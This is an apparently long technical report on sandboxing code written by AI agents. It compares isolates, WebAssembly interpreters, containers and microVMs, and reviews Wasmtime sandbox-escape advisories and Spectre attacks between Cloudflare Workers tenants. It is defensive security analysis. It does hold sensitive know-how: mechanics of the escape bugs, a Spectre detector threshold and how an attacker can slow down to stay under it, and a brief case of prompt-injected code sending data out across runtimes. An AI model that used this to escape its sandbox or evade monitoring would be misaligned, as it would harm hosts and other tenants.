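Long jobs are also a poor fit. Cloudflare limits CPU time to five minutes, and it regularly updates its runtime, giving requests on the old version up to 20 minutes to finish. A test suite that runs for an hour could lose its work partway through.

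A developer with a standalone WebAssembly runtime could add a host function that runs any shell command for the guest. This would fill most of the gaps in the table, but the commands would run outside the sandbox with the host's permissions, so the guest would no longer be effectively confined.

### Files and packages without a disk

Cloudflare's `@cloudflare/shell` gives agent code a virtual filesystem but no command line. The code calls functions on an object named `state` to read, write, search, compare and replace files, and the host carries out each call. The host keeps the files in a SQLite database and puts large ones in R2, Cloudflare's object storage, so all files persist from one snippet to the next.

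Some functions in `@cloudflare/shell` work on many files at once, which saves calls between the guest and the host and makes edits safer. Suppose an agent renames a function that appears in 40 files. A shell command that fails at the 25th file leaves the old name in the remaining files. With `@cloudflare/shell`, the program submits all 40 edits as one plan. According to Varda and colleagues, if any write fails, the earlier ones roll back automatically.

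The rollback covers only these files. It cannot withdraw a message that the program posted between two edits, and it doesn't help if all 40 edits succeed but the new name is wrong. A test would catch that, but the virtual filesystem cannot run one. Existing libraries that read files through Node.js get the isolate's temporary in-memory files, so the program has to copy data across from the workspace first.

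The host can use `@cloudflare/worker-bundler` to give the guest npm packages. The bundler takes the source code and a list of packages from the host, downloads the packages, combines everything with esbuild, and returns the modules that the Worker Loader expects. This happens before the guest starts, so the guest can use the packages without network access.

The bundler only helps with packages that are written in JavaScript or include a suitable WebAssembly version. It runs in a Worker, so it can't execute the install scripts that some packages use to download or compile native code. This is partly an advantage, because attackers also hide malware in install scripts. A package that needs child processes will still fail when the program calls it. A malicious package can use every binding the guest has, so the host should limit which packages the model may choose.

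Large packages also slow the isolate's start. Lumenize's *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare*, by developers who use both isolates and containers, reports that in tests on a local machine, a new isolate started in 1 ms with 1 KB of code, 2 ms with 100 KB, and 8 ms with 500 KB. Cloudflare caps a Worker at 64 MiB of code and requires it to start within a second.

### A smaller Python

Varda and colleagues say the only catch compared with containers is that the code must be written in JavaScript, and argue that models write every major language well. That argument is reasonable for short programs that call services, but fluency in JavaScript doesn't help when the task depends on a Python library with no JavaScript equivalent.

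Monty is an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust by Pydantic, the company behind a popular Python library for checking data. It runs inside the application's own process and reaches files, environment variables and the network only through functions that the developer provides. docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21* says Monty doesn't use the standard Python interpreter and can't call C code. That rules out NumPy and every other package with compiled parts. The same page describes the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time".

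Monty didn't support classes when Willison tried it in February (*Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, 2026). He doesn't consider this a problem for agents, because a model that gets an error message can rewrite its program without classes. In May he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, examine a newer release. The summary in *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) says that Monty still leaves out large parts of standard Python, but that unsupported features generally produce clean errors. It recommends Monty mainly for transforming data and calling a small set of trusted functions, uses that fit the sales manager's question well.

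If the model needs two seconds to rewrite a failed program, that takes as long as starting ten Docker containers, going by the startup time in Monty's documentation. Monty's microsecond startup therefore helps little unless the model usually gets the program right the first time.

Monty's safety depends on the interpreter, because nothing else separates the guest code from the application's memory. Willison had Claude Code compile Monty to WebAssembly, which adds a second sandbox around it. One of the two resulting versions is a Pyodide package, which needed a special build because Pyodide cannot load packages compiled for ordinary Linux. Any Python package with compiled parts also needs a special build to run in Pyodide.

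### How much faster is an isolate?

Varda and colleagues say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, which makes it about 100 times faster and 10 to 100 times more memory-efficient than a typical container. They don't publish the measurements behind these numbers. Figures from elsewhere include a comparison in a copy of Monty's documentation on Mintlify:

| What starts | Time | Who reports it |
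|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.06 ms | Monty's documentation |
| V8 isolate | 1 ms | Lumenize, on a local machine |
| WebAssembly in Wasmer | 66 ms | Monty's documentation |
| Docker container | 195 ms | Monty's documentation |
| MicroVM | Under 1 s | Deno, for Deno Sandbox |
| Hosted sandbox service | 1,033 ms | Monty's documentation |
| Cloudflare container | 2–3 s | Cloudflare, as quoted by Lumenize |
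| Pyodide | 2,800 ms | Monty's documentation |

Only Lumenize's figure comes from a source that wasn't selling one of the products compared, and it doesn't include the load or extra security layers of Cloudflare's production network. The numbers come from different machines, so only large differences mean much. If an isolate takes 1 to 5 ms, Docker's 195 ms is 39 to 195 times as long, which is consistent with Cloudflare's claim. A microVM that boots in just under a second would take nearly 200 times as long as a 5 ms isolate. Cloudflare's containers, which each run in a virtual machine, would take 400 to 600 times as long.

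The memory claim also has some outside support, though nearer the lower end of its range. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in Docker containers with Python and scientific libraries. Each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, which is 10 to 40 times as much as a 5 MB isolate.

Start-up time matters more when an agent often needs a new sandbox. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, running commands took less than 4% of the total time, and the model took most of the rest. Their agents kept one container for a whole task, which averaged 12.6 turns for the stronger models. Isolates make it practical to discard the sandbox after every snippet, since thirteen fresh ones at 5 ms each would add 65 ms to such a task. Thirteen fresh Cloudflare containers would add 26 to 39 seconds.

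Keeping a pool of containers running removes most of the wait, but idle containers still cost money. Varda and colleagues also warn that developers may be tempted to reuse a warm container for several tasks, which weakens the isolation between those tasks.

### What it costs

According to Cloudflare's *Pricing*, last updated in August 2026, the charge for Dynamic Workers is still $0.002 for each unique program per day. Cloudflare waived it during the beta period and began billing on 26 May 2026. For 500 one-off programs, the charge is

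500 × $0.002 = $1.00

Requests cost $0.30 per million, and processor time costs $0.02 per million milliseconds, including the time to start the isolate. If each program makes one request and uses 20 ms of processor time, these charges add $0.00035 for all 500 programs. An account that hasn't used up its 1,000 free programs for the month may pay nothing for them.

Isolates can cost more than a container now that Cloudflare charges per program. Lumenize called isolates essentially free, but wrote before that charge began. It estimates that Cloudflare's "basic" container, with a quarter of a processor core and 1 GiB of memory, costs about 1.4 cents an hour when it uses 20% of its processor time, the same as loading seven programs into isolates. An agent that writes 50 different snippets in an hour would cost 10 cents in isolates and 1.4 cents in one container, plus the container's charges for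 network traffic and for the Durable Object that supervises it. The comparison assumes that one user's snippets can safely share the container.

Isolates are much cheaper when the same code runs often. If the host loads a saved automation under a constant ID, a million runs in a day count as one program, so they cost $0.002 plus 30 cents for requests and the charge for processor time.

Varda and colleagues say the loading charge is typically negligible next to the cost of having a model write the code, but this depends on the model's price. In Rai's tests comparing code with tool calls, the Qwen model used 4,362 tokens per task. At that rate, the tokens cost as much as loading one program if the model's price is about 46 cents per million tokens. Large commercial models cost well above that, but some small open-weight models cost less.

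At large scale, memory is a better argument for isolates than price. Cloudflare's *Project Think* says that if 100 million office workers each had an agent, tens of millions of sessions might be active at once, which it calls unsustainable at current container prices. But at 1.4 cents an hour each, ten million containers running all year would cost about $1.2 billion, or $12 per worker, which an employer could well consider affordable. Ten million containers of the size Cheng and colleagues measured would need between 500 terabytes and 2 petabytes of memory, whereas ten million isolates at 5 MB each would need 50 terabytes.

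### The case for a whole computer

Cheng and colleagues gave seven models a container with a command line, a file editor and internet access, and compared their results with those of the same models answering directly. The non-programming tasks covered mathematics, science, long documents and following precise instructions. In mathematics, six of the seven models improved, by 4.2 to 15.5 percentage points. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, scored 13.5 points lower. It took nearly twice as many turns as the others and rarely did anything useful with the container.

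In one chemistry task, the model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names. It tried a Python chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict. It then installed Java, found a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, and ran it. None of this would have been possible in an isolate, and a developer could hardly have foreseen that the task would need a Java program.

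The experiment compares a full computer with no computer, so it can't show how much of the improvement an isolate would have provided. Among the stronger models, 21.1% of turns involved files and 12.5% involved calculation, while only 6.2% fetched something from the network or installed a package. A virtual filesystem and a small interpreter could have handled some of the file and calculation turns. But a task fails if one essential command is unavailable, so these percentages understate how often an agent needs a full computer.

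Containers also make the kernel's security tools available again. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a sandbox for generated code on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The code runs under a seccomp filter with a read-only system disk and has no administrator rights or access credentials. Network rules outside the sandbox block all traffic except to approved destinations.

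An ordinary container shares the machine's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability can be enough to let code escape. Podala Narasimha names two stronger options. gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel, which slows programs that make many system calls. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a microVM. The paper doesn't measure how well these defences work or how much they slow programs down.

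A microVM is the sounder choice for code from hostile strangers that needs native programs. Lumenize calls an isolate arguably safer than a virtual machine because the guest has no files, processes or kernel to attack, but this overlooks V8, which is a larger target than a typical hypervisor.

### Sending each task to the lightest runtime

Many products need to run both kinds of task, so several designs combine the runtimes. *Project Think* starts the agent with only its stored files, then lets it add an isolate, npm packages, a browser and finally a full Linux sandbox. sysdesign-wiki quotes the principle that the agent should be useful with its stored files alone. The Linux sandbox synchronises its files with the agent's workspace, so the agent could search and edit a project in isolates and start a container only for the tests.

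Cloudflare's *Your agent needs a computer, not a container* introduces `@cloudflare/computer`, an early preview in which the platform selects an isolate, a container or a browser. Work on files, data and git repositories can run in an isolate. Commands that need Linux, npm or a native binary run in a container with the same files. The `git clone` in the bug-fixing example may therefore not need a container, although the tests still do.

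A browser is a native program, so it also needs a container. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare rebuilt its browser service around pools of already running browsers because agents use browsers in short bursts, which did not suit infrastructure designed for people's long sessions.

Developers can also make the choice in advance. Lumenize runs short access checks in isolates and plans to check TypeScript types in containers, because the type checker is a native program. Checking a project with 100 types took 91 ms on a local machine. Starting a container would take 20 to 30 times as long, which Lumenize accepts because it can save and reuse the results. In Helix Agents' framework, the developer declares whether an agent needs scripts, files or a shell. A session that requests a shell from the isolate provider fails before the agent does any work.

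A developer choosing by hand can usually decide based on the language and tools the code needs. An isolate suits short JavaScript that calls services. A WebAssembly interpreter suits short scripts inside an application on the developer's own servers, especially Python scripts that don't need compiled packages. A repository's build and tests need a container, or a microVM if the users don't trust one another.

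Moving a task between runtimes can also change what the code is allowed to do. An isolate might have no network access while the container beside it can reach the whole internet. Lumenize lists full internet access as the default for Cloudflare's containers. Code influenced by a prompt injection could then write data to a shared file in the isolate and use a command in the container to send it out. The host therefore has to apply the same network rules to both.

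Restarting a failed program in a heavier runtime can also repeat writes it has already made, which is the problem ToolPro addresses. A host can avoid this by choosing the runtime before the program starts, or by allowing only reads on the first attempt.

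## How often does the engine itself fail?

A narrow set of host functions protects the host only if the guest cannot bypass the engine. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes running financial agents' code in WebAssembly, which it calls "a mathematically secure sandbox" that would keep hostile code "permanently trapped". For the mathematical claim, the paper cites a post on dev.to, where developers publish their own articles.

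A proof can show at most that the rules in the WebAssembly standard confine a program. An engine has to implement those rules, and engines contain bugs. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* has entries for every year since 2021.

### The April 2026 audit

The best recent evidence on how many mistakes remain comes from Wasmtime's own developers. In spring 2026, team members at Mozilla, Akamai, the software company F5 and the University of California San Diego spent three weeks searching Wasmtime with language-model agents. The agents read the source code for possible flaws, then tried to confirm each one by writing a program that triggered it. The team concentrated on the compilers and on the parts of the runtime written in unsafe Rust, where the programmer rather than the Rust compiler must guarantee memory safety.

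The search found 11 security flaws. On 9 April the developers released fixes and 12 advisories, the most they had ever published at once. The twelfth advisory covered a minor flaw that a user had found in ordinary use and that guest code could not trigger. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the 12 advisories were three times the total for all of 2025, which implies four that year.

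The 11 flaws from the search were in these parts of Wasmtime:

| Part | Flaws | Highest severity (out of 10) | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, an optional compiler | 4 | Critical, 9.0 | Access to host memory, or a crash |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | Critical, 9.0 | Access to host memory, or a crash |
| Conversion of text passed between components | 3 | Moderate, 6.9 | Usually a crash; access to host memory under some settings |
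| Conversion of other component values | 1 | Moderate, 5.6 | A crash |
| Reuse of memory between guests | 1 | Low, 2.3 | One guest's data visible to the next, under unusual settings |

The two critical flaws were both sandbox escapes. By the project's own ratings, they doubled the number of critical advisories in its history.

Neither critical flaw affected hosts that kept the default settings. Nor did either affect Cranelift on x86-64 processors, the combination that production systems have used most and developers have examined most closely. The Winch flaw could affect only hosts that had chosen Winch. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34987*, the developers confirmed it on 64-bit ARM processors, while on x86-64 it is theoretical and may not be reachable. The Cranelift flaw occurred only on ARM, and only if the host had changed a default setting.

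The other flaws still mattered to hosts with many guests, because most of them could crash the host process.

### Checking one address and using another

The critical Cranelift flaw involved 64-bit memories, which need an explicit bounds check. The check is useful only if it tests the same address the processor then uses.

ARM processors have load instructions that can do part of the address calculation. To reduce the number of instructions, Cranelift has rules that merge the calculation into the load when the result would be the same. One of these rules tested its conditions incorrectly, so Cranelift sometimes merged a calculation that the load instruction could not perform correctly, while the bounds check still used the original calculation.

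Suppose a guest has 65,536 bytes of memory. The check calculates address 4,000, which is within that memory, and allows the access. If the merged instruction calculates 6,000,000,000 instead, the processor reads from that address, which may be in the host's memory. Validation can't detect this because the guest's program is valid and the error is in the translation.

JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory, explains why the default settings prevented the flaw. Wasmtime normally adds code to protect against Spectre, a class of attacks that exploit the processor's guesses about what a program will do next. With this protection on, Cranelift doesn't produce the kind of load that the faulty rule mistranslated. A host could lose the protection unintentionally, because turning off the use of processor faults to catch bad memory accesses also turns it off.

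Default settings did not help with a similar flaw in 2023. On x86-64, Cranelift normally omits the bounds check for 32-bit memories and relies on guard pages, because an address plus an offset always fits in 33 bits. GitLab's list describes a bug that let some calculations produce 35 bits. An access could then land up to

2³⁵ bytes = 32 GiB

from the start of the memory, although Wasmtime's default settings protected only about 6 GB. The compiler had correctly left out the check for the addresses that WebAssembly allows, then generated code that used other addresses.

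### What the proof missed

The critical April bug was in a set of Cranelift rules that researchers had formally verified. These lowering rules translate operations in the compiler's internal language into machine instructions. To verify a rule, researchers describe the operation and the instructions mathematically, then use software to prove that both give the same result for every possible input, whereas a test can try only some inputs.

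The researchers published this work at peer-reviewed conferences, but their mathematical model was separate from Cranelift's source code. Wasmtime 32 changed the rules and introduced the bug. Nobody updated the model, so the proof covered only the old rules when the new ones were released to users. When the developers updated the model after the search, the verifier flagged the same bug that the language models had found.

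The developers now plan to move the verification into Wasmtime's main repository, so that every change to a lowering rule has to pass it. This would close the gap that let the April bug through. Since the verification covers only Cranelift's lowering rules, it could have caught at most two of the 11 flaws. Catching flaws in Winch, text conversion and the WASI functions would require other methods.

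### What the tests missed

Wasmtime's developers also rely on fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of test inputs and looks for crashes or wrong results. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes Wasmtime continuously, but it has no ARM machines. The developers fuzzed it on ARM only occasionally, when they changed code that affected ARM. The Bytecode Alliance calls this "a significant shortcoming", but says the developers don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the ARM bugs.

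Recent Macs and many cloud servers use ARM processors, so a developer may test agent code on one kind of processor and deploy it on another.

The flaws in text conversion had a different cause. The component model moves text checks from each developer's host functions into the runtime, which saves work but means that one mistake can affect many applications. In one of the April flaws, Wasmtime checked the length of text in UTF-16, which uses two-byte units, by comparing the number of units, rather than bytes, with the available memory. For text of 1,000 units, it checked that 1,000 bytes were available and then read 2,000.

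Wasmtime had a fuzzer for this code, but it used only valid text. The developers have found tests with invalid text much harder to write, because these must specify which inputs should cause a trap, while tests with valid text can just compare what one component sends with what the other receives. Hostile guests are likely to send invalid text, so the fuzzer left out the cases that mattered most for security. According to the Bytecode Alliance, it could conceivably have found all three text flaws if it had included invalid text.

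### Advisories since April

The project's mailing list and several vulnerability databases together give this approximate count for 2026:

| Released | Advisories | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 4 | Moderate, by the project's rating |
| 9 April | 12 | Critical |
| 30 April | 1 | Moderate |
| 21 May | 1 | High |
| June to August | 5 | High |
| October | 3 | Critical |

*Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced the 30 April advisory, which concerned a crash that occurred when a guest requested an enormous table. The later advisories include several flaws in WASI's file functions, which were not the focus of the April search.

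The advisory in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton and Hickey, 2026) concerned read-only files. A host can let a guest read the files in a directory without letting it change them. Opening a file with the truncation option empties it, but Wasmtime's permission check did not count this as writing, so a guest could destroy data it was only supposed to read.

GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes another way around the same restriction. A hard link gives a file a second name, possibly in another directory. Wasmtime applied the permissions of whichever directory the guest used to reach the file, so a file could be read-only under one name and writable under the other. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53648 · Crates.Io · Wasmtime-Wasi* (2026) appears to record the same flaw, dated 24 June with a severity of 6.5.

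A more serious flaw let guests leave the directories the host had opened for them. The cause was a mistake in handling a slash at the end of a path. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates the flaw at 8.8.

Wasmtime's file functions are written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. It doesn't prevent a programmer from forgetting that truncation changes a file.

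The October entries come from vuln.today's *Wasmtime*, a tracker with machine-written summaries, so their details are less certain than those of the April flaws. It lists two sandbox escapes in Cranelift, each with a severity of 9.9:

- On ARM, a jump in a program with an extremely large branch table could go to code that an attacker had chosen. The bug dates from 2020, and the fixed versions are 36.0.19, 48.0.7 and 49.0.4.
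- On any processor, a very large function could overflow the numbers that Cranelift uses to identify values, so that it confused one value with another. This affected version 36 before 36.0.19, earlier versions, and versions 37 to 42.

If the second summary is right, Cranelift on x86-64 was less safe in April than it seemed. The search had found no critical flaw there, but many hosts were still running versions with this bug, including version 36, which the developers still support.

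### Which flaws can an agent's script reach?

Severity scores assume that the attacker can reach the affected part of the engine. According to vuln.today, the October overflow threatens hosts that compile untrusted modules, but not those that run only their own. Running an agent's Python code in an interpreter is therefore usually safer, because the engine compiles the interpreter and the agent's script is only data.

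The script can, however, try to open a file through the interpreter. Flaws in WASI's file functions may therefore be easier for agent code to reach than a critical compiler flaw, despite their lower scores. A host that gives its interpreter no directories avoids the three file flaws described above. If the agent needs files, the host can give it a copy of a directory, stored with nothing else of value beside it. A guest that breaks out of that directory may still reach other files that the host process can open. Running the host process in a container with few files reduces this risk.

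A platform that accepts WebAssembly modules from customers has to treat both kinds of flaw as urgent. So does a developer whose agents write Rust and compile it to WebAssembly, because the agents' code then determines what the engine compiles.

### More bugs, or more searching?

Wasmtime had about 26 advisories between January and late October 2026, compared with four in all of 2025. The risk of using it did not necessarily rise in the same proportion.

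Several of the flaws were old, so users were also exposed to them in 2025, when the advisory count was low. The critical Cranelift bug had been present since version 32, and the other critical April flaw affected Winch from version 25 onwards. If vuln.today is right about the October branch-table bug, it had been in Cranelift for about six years. The April release raised the advisory count, but it made Wasmtime safer for everyone who installed it.

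The language models don't explain the whole increase. The project published four advisories in January and February, before the three-week search began, which was as many as in the whole previous year. Part of that count came from the February release that limited how much of the host's resources a guest could use. A single project publishes so few advisories that a change from one year to the next can also be partly chance.

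Bytecode Alliance reports that the search found fewer flaws after the first week and no new ones after the second. This suggests that the team had found most of what its tools could find in the code it examined, but it doesn't show that few bugs remained. The April team did not report the October branch-table flaw, which was in Cranelift, one of the search's main targets.

Two teams working separately could give a better estimate of how many flaws remain. If each found ten flaws and nine were the same, probably few similar flaws would remain, but if only one was the same, there would probably be many more. The April team's members worked together, so their results can't be compared this way, and no one has published such a comparison for Wasmtime.

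The number of security releases is also a poor guide to which engine is safest. The Bytecode Alliance's mailing list shows five in 2025 for WAMR, a smaller runtime, and four for Wasmtime. An engine could have none simply because nobody has examined it. The number also depends on what a project counts as a security flaw. Wasmtime includes many host crashes, which a project concerned mainly with stolen data might leave out.

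Attackers can use the same tools. A language model that can find a flaw in source code can also help someone work out what a published fix repaired, so systems are at greater risk until the fix is installed. Wasmtime's developers plan to scan the code continuously with such models and to require a scan before they give any new feature their highest level of support.

### V8 and the patch gap

Cloudflare acknowledges that V8 is more complex than a virtual machine and therefore has a larger attack surface. A hypervisor mainly divides up memory and processor time and emulates a few devices, while V8 has several compilers and a large library of built-in functions.

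V8 also gets far more scrutiny. Google runs automated fuzzing on it and regularly pays rewards of at least $10,000 for sandbox escapes. This reduces the number of flaws that only attackers know about, but it also leads to frequent fixes, which attackers can study to find weaknesses in older versions.

V8 is open source, and its developers publish each security fix to everyone at the same time. Anyone can then compare the old and new code and start writing an attack on systems that still run the old version. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation. Cloudflare says its gap is under 24 hours. Its systems automatically build a new version of the Workers runtime when a fix appears, then install it across the network once a reviewer approves it. A fix that V8's team in Munich publishes during its working day is usually installed before the US working day ends.

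Cloudflare compares this with Chrome, whose patch gap Google once reduced from 33 days to 15. Those figures are old and may not reflect Chrome's current performance. Cloudflare also has an easier task because it controls the machines and doesn't have to wait for people to restart their browsers.

Installing fixes quickly can make up for some of V8's extra bugs. Suppose an engine has 20 serious fixes a year and a hypervisor has two. A platform that installs each engine fix within a day has a publicly known hole for at most 20 days a year, while a platform that takes 15 days to install each hypervisor fix has one for up to 30 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why comparing bug counts alone can mislead.

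Fast patching doesn't protect against a flaw that an attacker finds before V8's developers do, so Cloudflare also relies on other layers, such as the V8 sandbox, memory protection keys and the outer sandbox. An attacker who wants another tenant's data has to find a bug in V8 and also get past some of these layers. These layers are a reasonable answer to the higher number of bugs, though Cloudflare hasn't published figures showing how its whole system compares with a hypervisor.

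### What a self-hosted user lacks

A developer who runs an engine on their own server has to organise the patching. Wasmtime's developers announced their April security release three days in advance and said only that it would fix a critical flaw (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*). They gave one day's notice of the May release. Someone has to read these announcements, test the new version and install it, including at weekends and during holidays.

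The engine is often embedded in other software, which adds steps to patching. A desktop application might use a Python package that contains Wasmtime. After Wasmtime's developers publish a fix, the package's maintainer has to release an update, the application's developer has to adopt it, and the user has to install the new version of the application. The patch gap is the sum of these delays, and the user may not know that the application contains a WebAssembly engine.

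The Linux distribution Debian is an example of this delay. RustSec lists fixes for the file-system escape in versions 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3 and 47.0.4. In September 2026, Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* still marked all of Debian's Wasmtime packages as vulnerable. The testing and unstable editions had 36.0.13, one release before the fix. The stable edition had 26.0.1, from a line that Wasmtime's developers had not fixed, so Debian's maintainers would have to adapt a fix themselves or move to a newer line. The stable edition also lacked the fix for a less severe flaw from July, although the testing edition had it, according to Debian's *TEMP-0000000-72DB32*.

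Many developers install Wasmtime directly from Rust's package registry and can update sooner. They should choose a version that still receives fixes and check it against new advisories automatically.

Developers who host the engine themselves also have to build the other layers. Without them, an escape from a library such as Wasmtime gives the attacker the application's files, keys and network access. Developers can move the engine into a separate process that holds no secrets, and run that process in a container with a strict system-call filter. Because the process is small and does predictable work, the filter can be much tighter than one around the whole application.

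Some precautions need no extra software. The developer can keep Cranelift, the guard pages and the Spectre protection at their defaults, and turn off features the guests don't use, such as 64-bit memories. Each of these steps would have blocked at least one of the April flaws. A company that self-hosts and runs only its own agents also avoids a risk of shared platforms, where strangers can upload modules designed to attack the compiler.

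## Can one tenant read another's secrets through the processor?

Yes, researchers have done it on Cloudflare's live service, although they attacked only their own programs and Cloudflare has since strengthened its defences. They used Spectre, a class of attacks that Google's Project Zero and others disclosed in January 2018. Spectre exploits speculative execution, which modern processors use to save time, so an engine such as V8 or Wasmtime can leak data even if it has no bugs.

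### A guess that leaves a trace

A processor often reaches a branch, a point where the program can continue in one of two ways, before it has the data that decides between them. It predicts the path from earlier outcomes and starts executing that path. This saves time if the prediction is correct; otherwise, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

Suppose a guest has an array of 10 elements and tries to read element 5,000. The engine's code compares the index with the array's length and blocks the read. But if the last thousand reads were all valid, the processor may predict that this one is too, and load whatever is stored at that position before the comparison finishes. It then discards the value without returning it to the guest.

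The discarded work still affects the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this to a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back, leaving footprints in the mud. The processor reads cached data a few nanoseconds faster than data stored elsewhere. If the discarded steps loaded something into the cache only when a secret bit was 1, a program that can measure that difference can work out the bit.

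Spectre only lets an attacker read memory, but that is enough to steal another tenant's API key. V8's developers consider ordinary engine bugs much worse, because those can also let an attacker change memory or run machine code.

### Why a shared process is more exposed

Each process has its own address space, so a wrong prediction by the processor in one process doesn't normally expose another's data. Processor updates also stop one process from influencing the predictions made in another. Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) that programs within the same process have no comparable protection. Only the engine's checks separate tenants there, and the processor can mispredict the results of those checks.

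V8's developers first tried to fix the problem inside the engine. Instructions that stop the processor from running ahead made a standard benchmark two to three times slower. Another method, which wipes any data read after a wrong prediction, slowed it by less than 20%. But later compiler changes effectively undid important protections at least once, and the developers found one variant of Spectre impossible to stop in software. They concluded that untrusted code can, in principle, read all of its process's memory, and that the only effective remedy is to keep secrets in a different process. By May 2018, Chrome was separating websites this way on as many platforms as possible.

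V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* gives similar advice to companies that build V8 into their products. V8's protections are off by default on platforms where the product is expected to use separate processes.

Cloudflare rejected separate processes because of their overhead, and measurements in the 2021 study give some support to the company's estimate of a tenfold increase in CPU use. In a load test with typical light Workers, giving each one its own process raised CPU time eightfold and memory use two- to fivefold. For one unusually demanding Worker, CPU time rose by only about 60% and memory use by 20% to 70%. The prototype was not optimised, so a finished version might have less overhead.

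Separate processes and virtual machines don't fully prevent these attacks either. Researchers keep finding new variants that affect them, and operating-system and processor makers keep releasing fixes. Platforms that rely on processes or virtual machines benefit from those fixes, but Cloudflare needs its own defences between isolates.

### Taking away the clock

Cloudflare's main defence was to stop guests from measuring time. In a Worker, `Date.now()` returns the time of the last input or output, such as the arrival of a network message, and doesn't advance while the program computes. A program that reads the time before and after a loop of a million iterations gets the same value.

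Cloudflare Workers also bans threads to keep code from measuring time precisely, since one thread could act as a clock by counting steadily while another worked. Workers don't have shared memory either, because it would let threads exchange the count. Cloudflare accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly because native programs can often read the processor's high-precision clock.

Browser makers took weaker measures than Cloudflare did in Workers. Chrome reduced the precision of its finest clock from 5 to 100 microseconds and added random variation, and all the main browsers disabled shared memory. According to Cloudflare, browsers can't restrict clocks and shared memory as much as Workers does because existing websites depend on them.

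But Workers can communicate with other computers, which have clocks. Network delays vary by much more than the few nanoseconds' difference an attacker needs to detect, so the attacker learns almost nothing from a single outside measurement. The attacker can overcome this by enlarging the difference and averaging many measurements. V8's developers had already enlarged a difference to 600 microseconds in their own tests.

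Cloudflare knew that frozen clocks would only slow an attack. It argued that this would leave time for other defences to slow the attack further, until it took too long to be useful, like guessing a good encryption key. The safety of Workers therefore depended on how fast an attacker could read another tenant's secrets.

### The 2021 estimate

Cloudflare and Graz University of Technology (TU Graz), whose researchers had helped discover Spectre, studied this in 2019 and early 2020. They produced an attack that could leak 120 bits an hour.

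That figure was an estimate for ideal conditions. The researchers ran the attack on a local copy of Workers. The machine had no other load and also hosted the outside clock. They assumed that the attacker knew where the secret was and that every attempt succeeded. At the time, Workers had a default CPU limit of 50 milliseconds, which was too short for the attack to work.

Cloudflare's 2021 blog post *Dynamic Process Isolation*, which has the same title as the paper, concludes that a real attack would probably be too slow to matter. Cloudflare restarted every process at least once a week, so the contents of memory would probably change before an attacker could read them. The paper is more cautious. It says that 120 bits an hour is no immediate threat, but warns that slow demonstrations of such attacks often need only more engineering to become practical.

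The researchers therefore built a further defence, Dynamic Process Isolation. It looks for Workers that behave like a Spectre attack and moves them into their own processes, where the kernel's defences apply.

The detector uses counters built into the processor. A Spectre attack usually repeats a small piece of code with many branches, while an ordinary program moves through more of its code. The detector therefore divides the number of branches by the number of lookups in the iTLB, a part of the processor that keeps track of where code is in memory:

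score = branches ÷ iTLB lookups

In one test, the kind of Spectre attack that exploits bounds checks scored about 423,000. The researchers tried several thresholds on Cloudflare's production machines:

| Threshold | Innocent Workers flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 21.41% |
| 4,096 | 0.61% |
| 8,192 | 0.26% |
| 65,536 | None |

They chose a threshold of 4,096. A threshold of 65,536 would have caught the full-speed attack with no false alarms, but an attacker could slow down to stay below it. To stay under 4,096, the researchers had to slow their attack to about 1 bit an hour.

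False alarms do little harm, because a wrongly flagged Worker keeps running in a new process and just uses more resources. A detector that shut programs down would have to be far more accurate. The monitoring slowed Workers by about 2%.

The researchers could not measure how many real attacks the detector would miss, because they assumed that nobody was attacking the production system. The detector caught their own attack, all 13 working samples from a standard collection and 100 computer-generated variants. These tests covered the attacks known at the time, mostly run without trying to hide them. The paper and its peer-reviewed version, *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2022), nevertheless claim that the defence fully mitigates Spectre attacks between tenants.

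### The attack on the live service

In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, published in August 2026, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues describe research from 2024 and early 2025 in which they attacked the production service with all its usual defences running. Schwarzl, who had led the earlier study at Graz, was by then working for Cloudflare. The team put a login token in one of its own Workers and read it from another in the same process, without accessing any customer's data.

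The attack read up to 12 bits a second with an accuracy of 99.16%. That is 360 times the earlier rate:

12 bits × 3,600 seconds = 43,200 bits an hour

43,200 ÷ 120 = 360

Consider a secret of 1,600 bits, which is 200 characters of text. The two rates give

1,600 ÷ 120 = 13.3 hours

1,600 ÷ 12 = 133 seconds

At the new rate, an attacker could read a 1,600-bit access key in a little over two minutes. If the key expired after an hour, the attacker could use it for most of that time, whereas at the old rate it would have expired long before the attacker had read it all. About 13 of the bits would be wrong, but reading the key a few more times to correct them would still take only minutes.

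The researchers took these measurements under conditions that favoured the attacker, at night on a machine using 10% to 25% of its processor capacity, with the outside clock on the same machine. Heavier traffic slowed the attack without stopping it. The 2021 figure came from even easier conditions and assumed perfect success, so the real improvement was probably greater than 360-fold.

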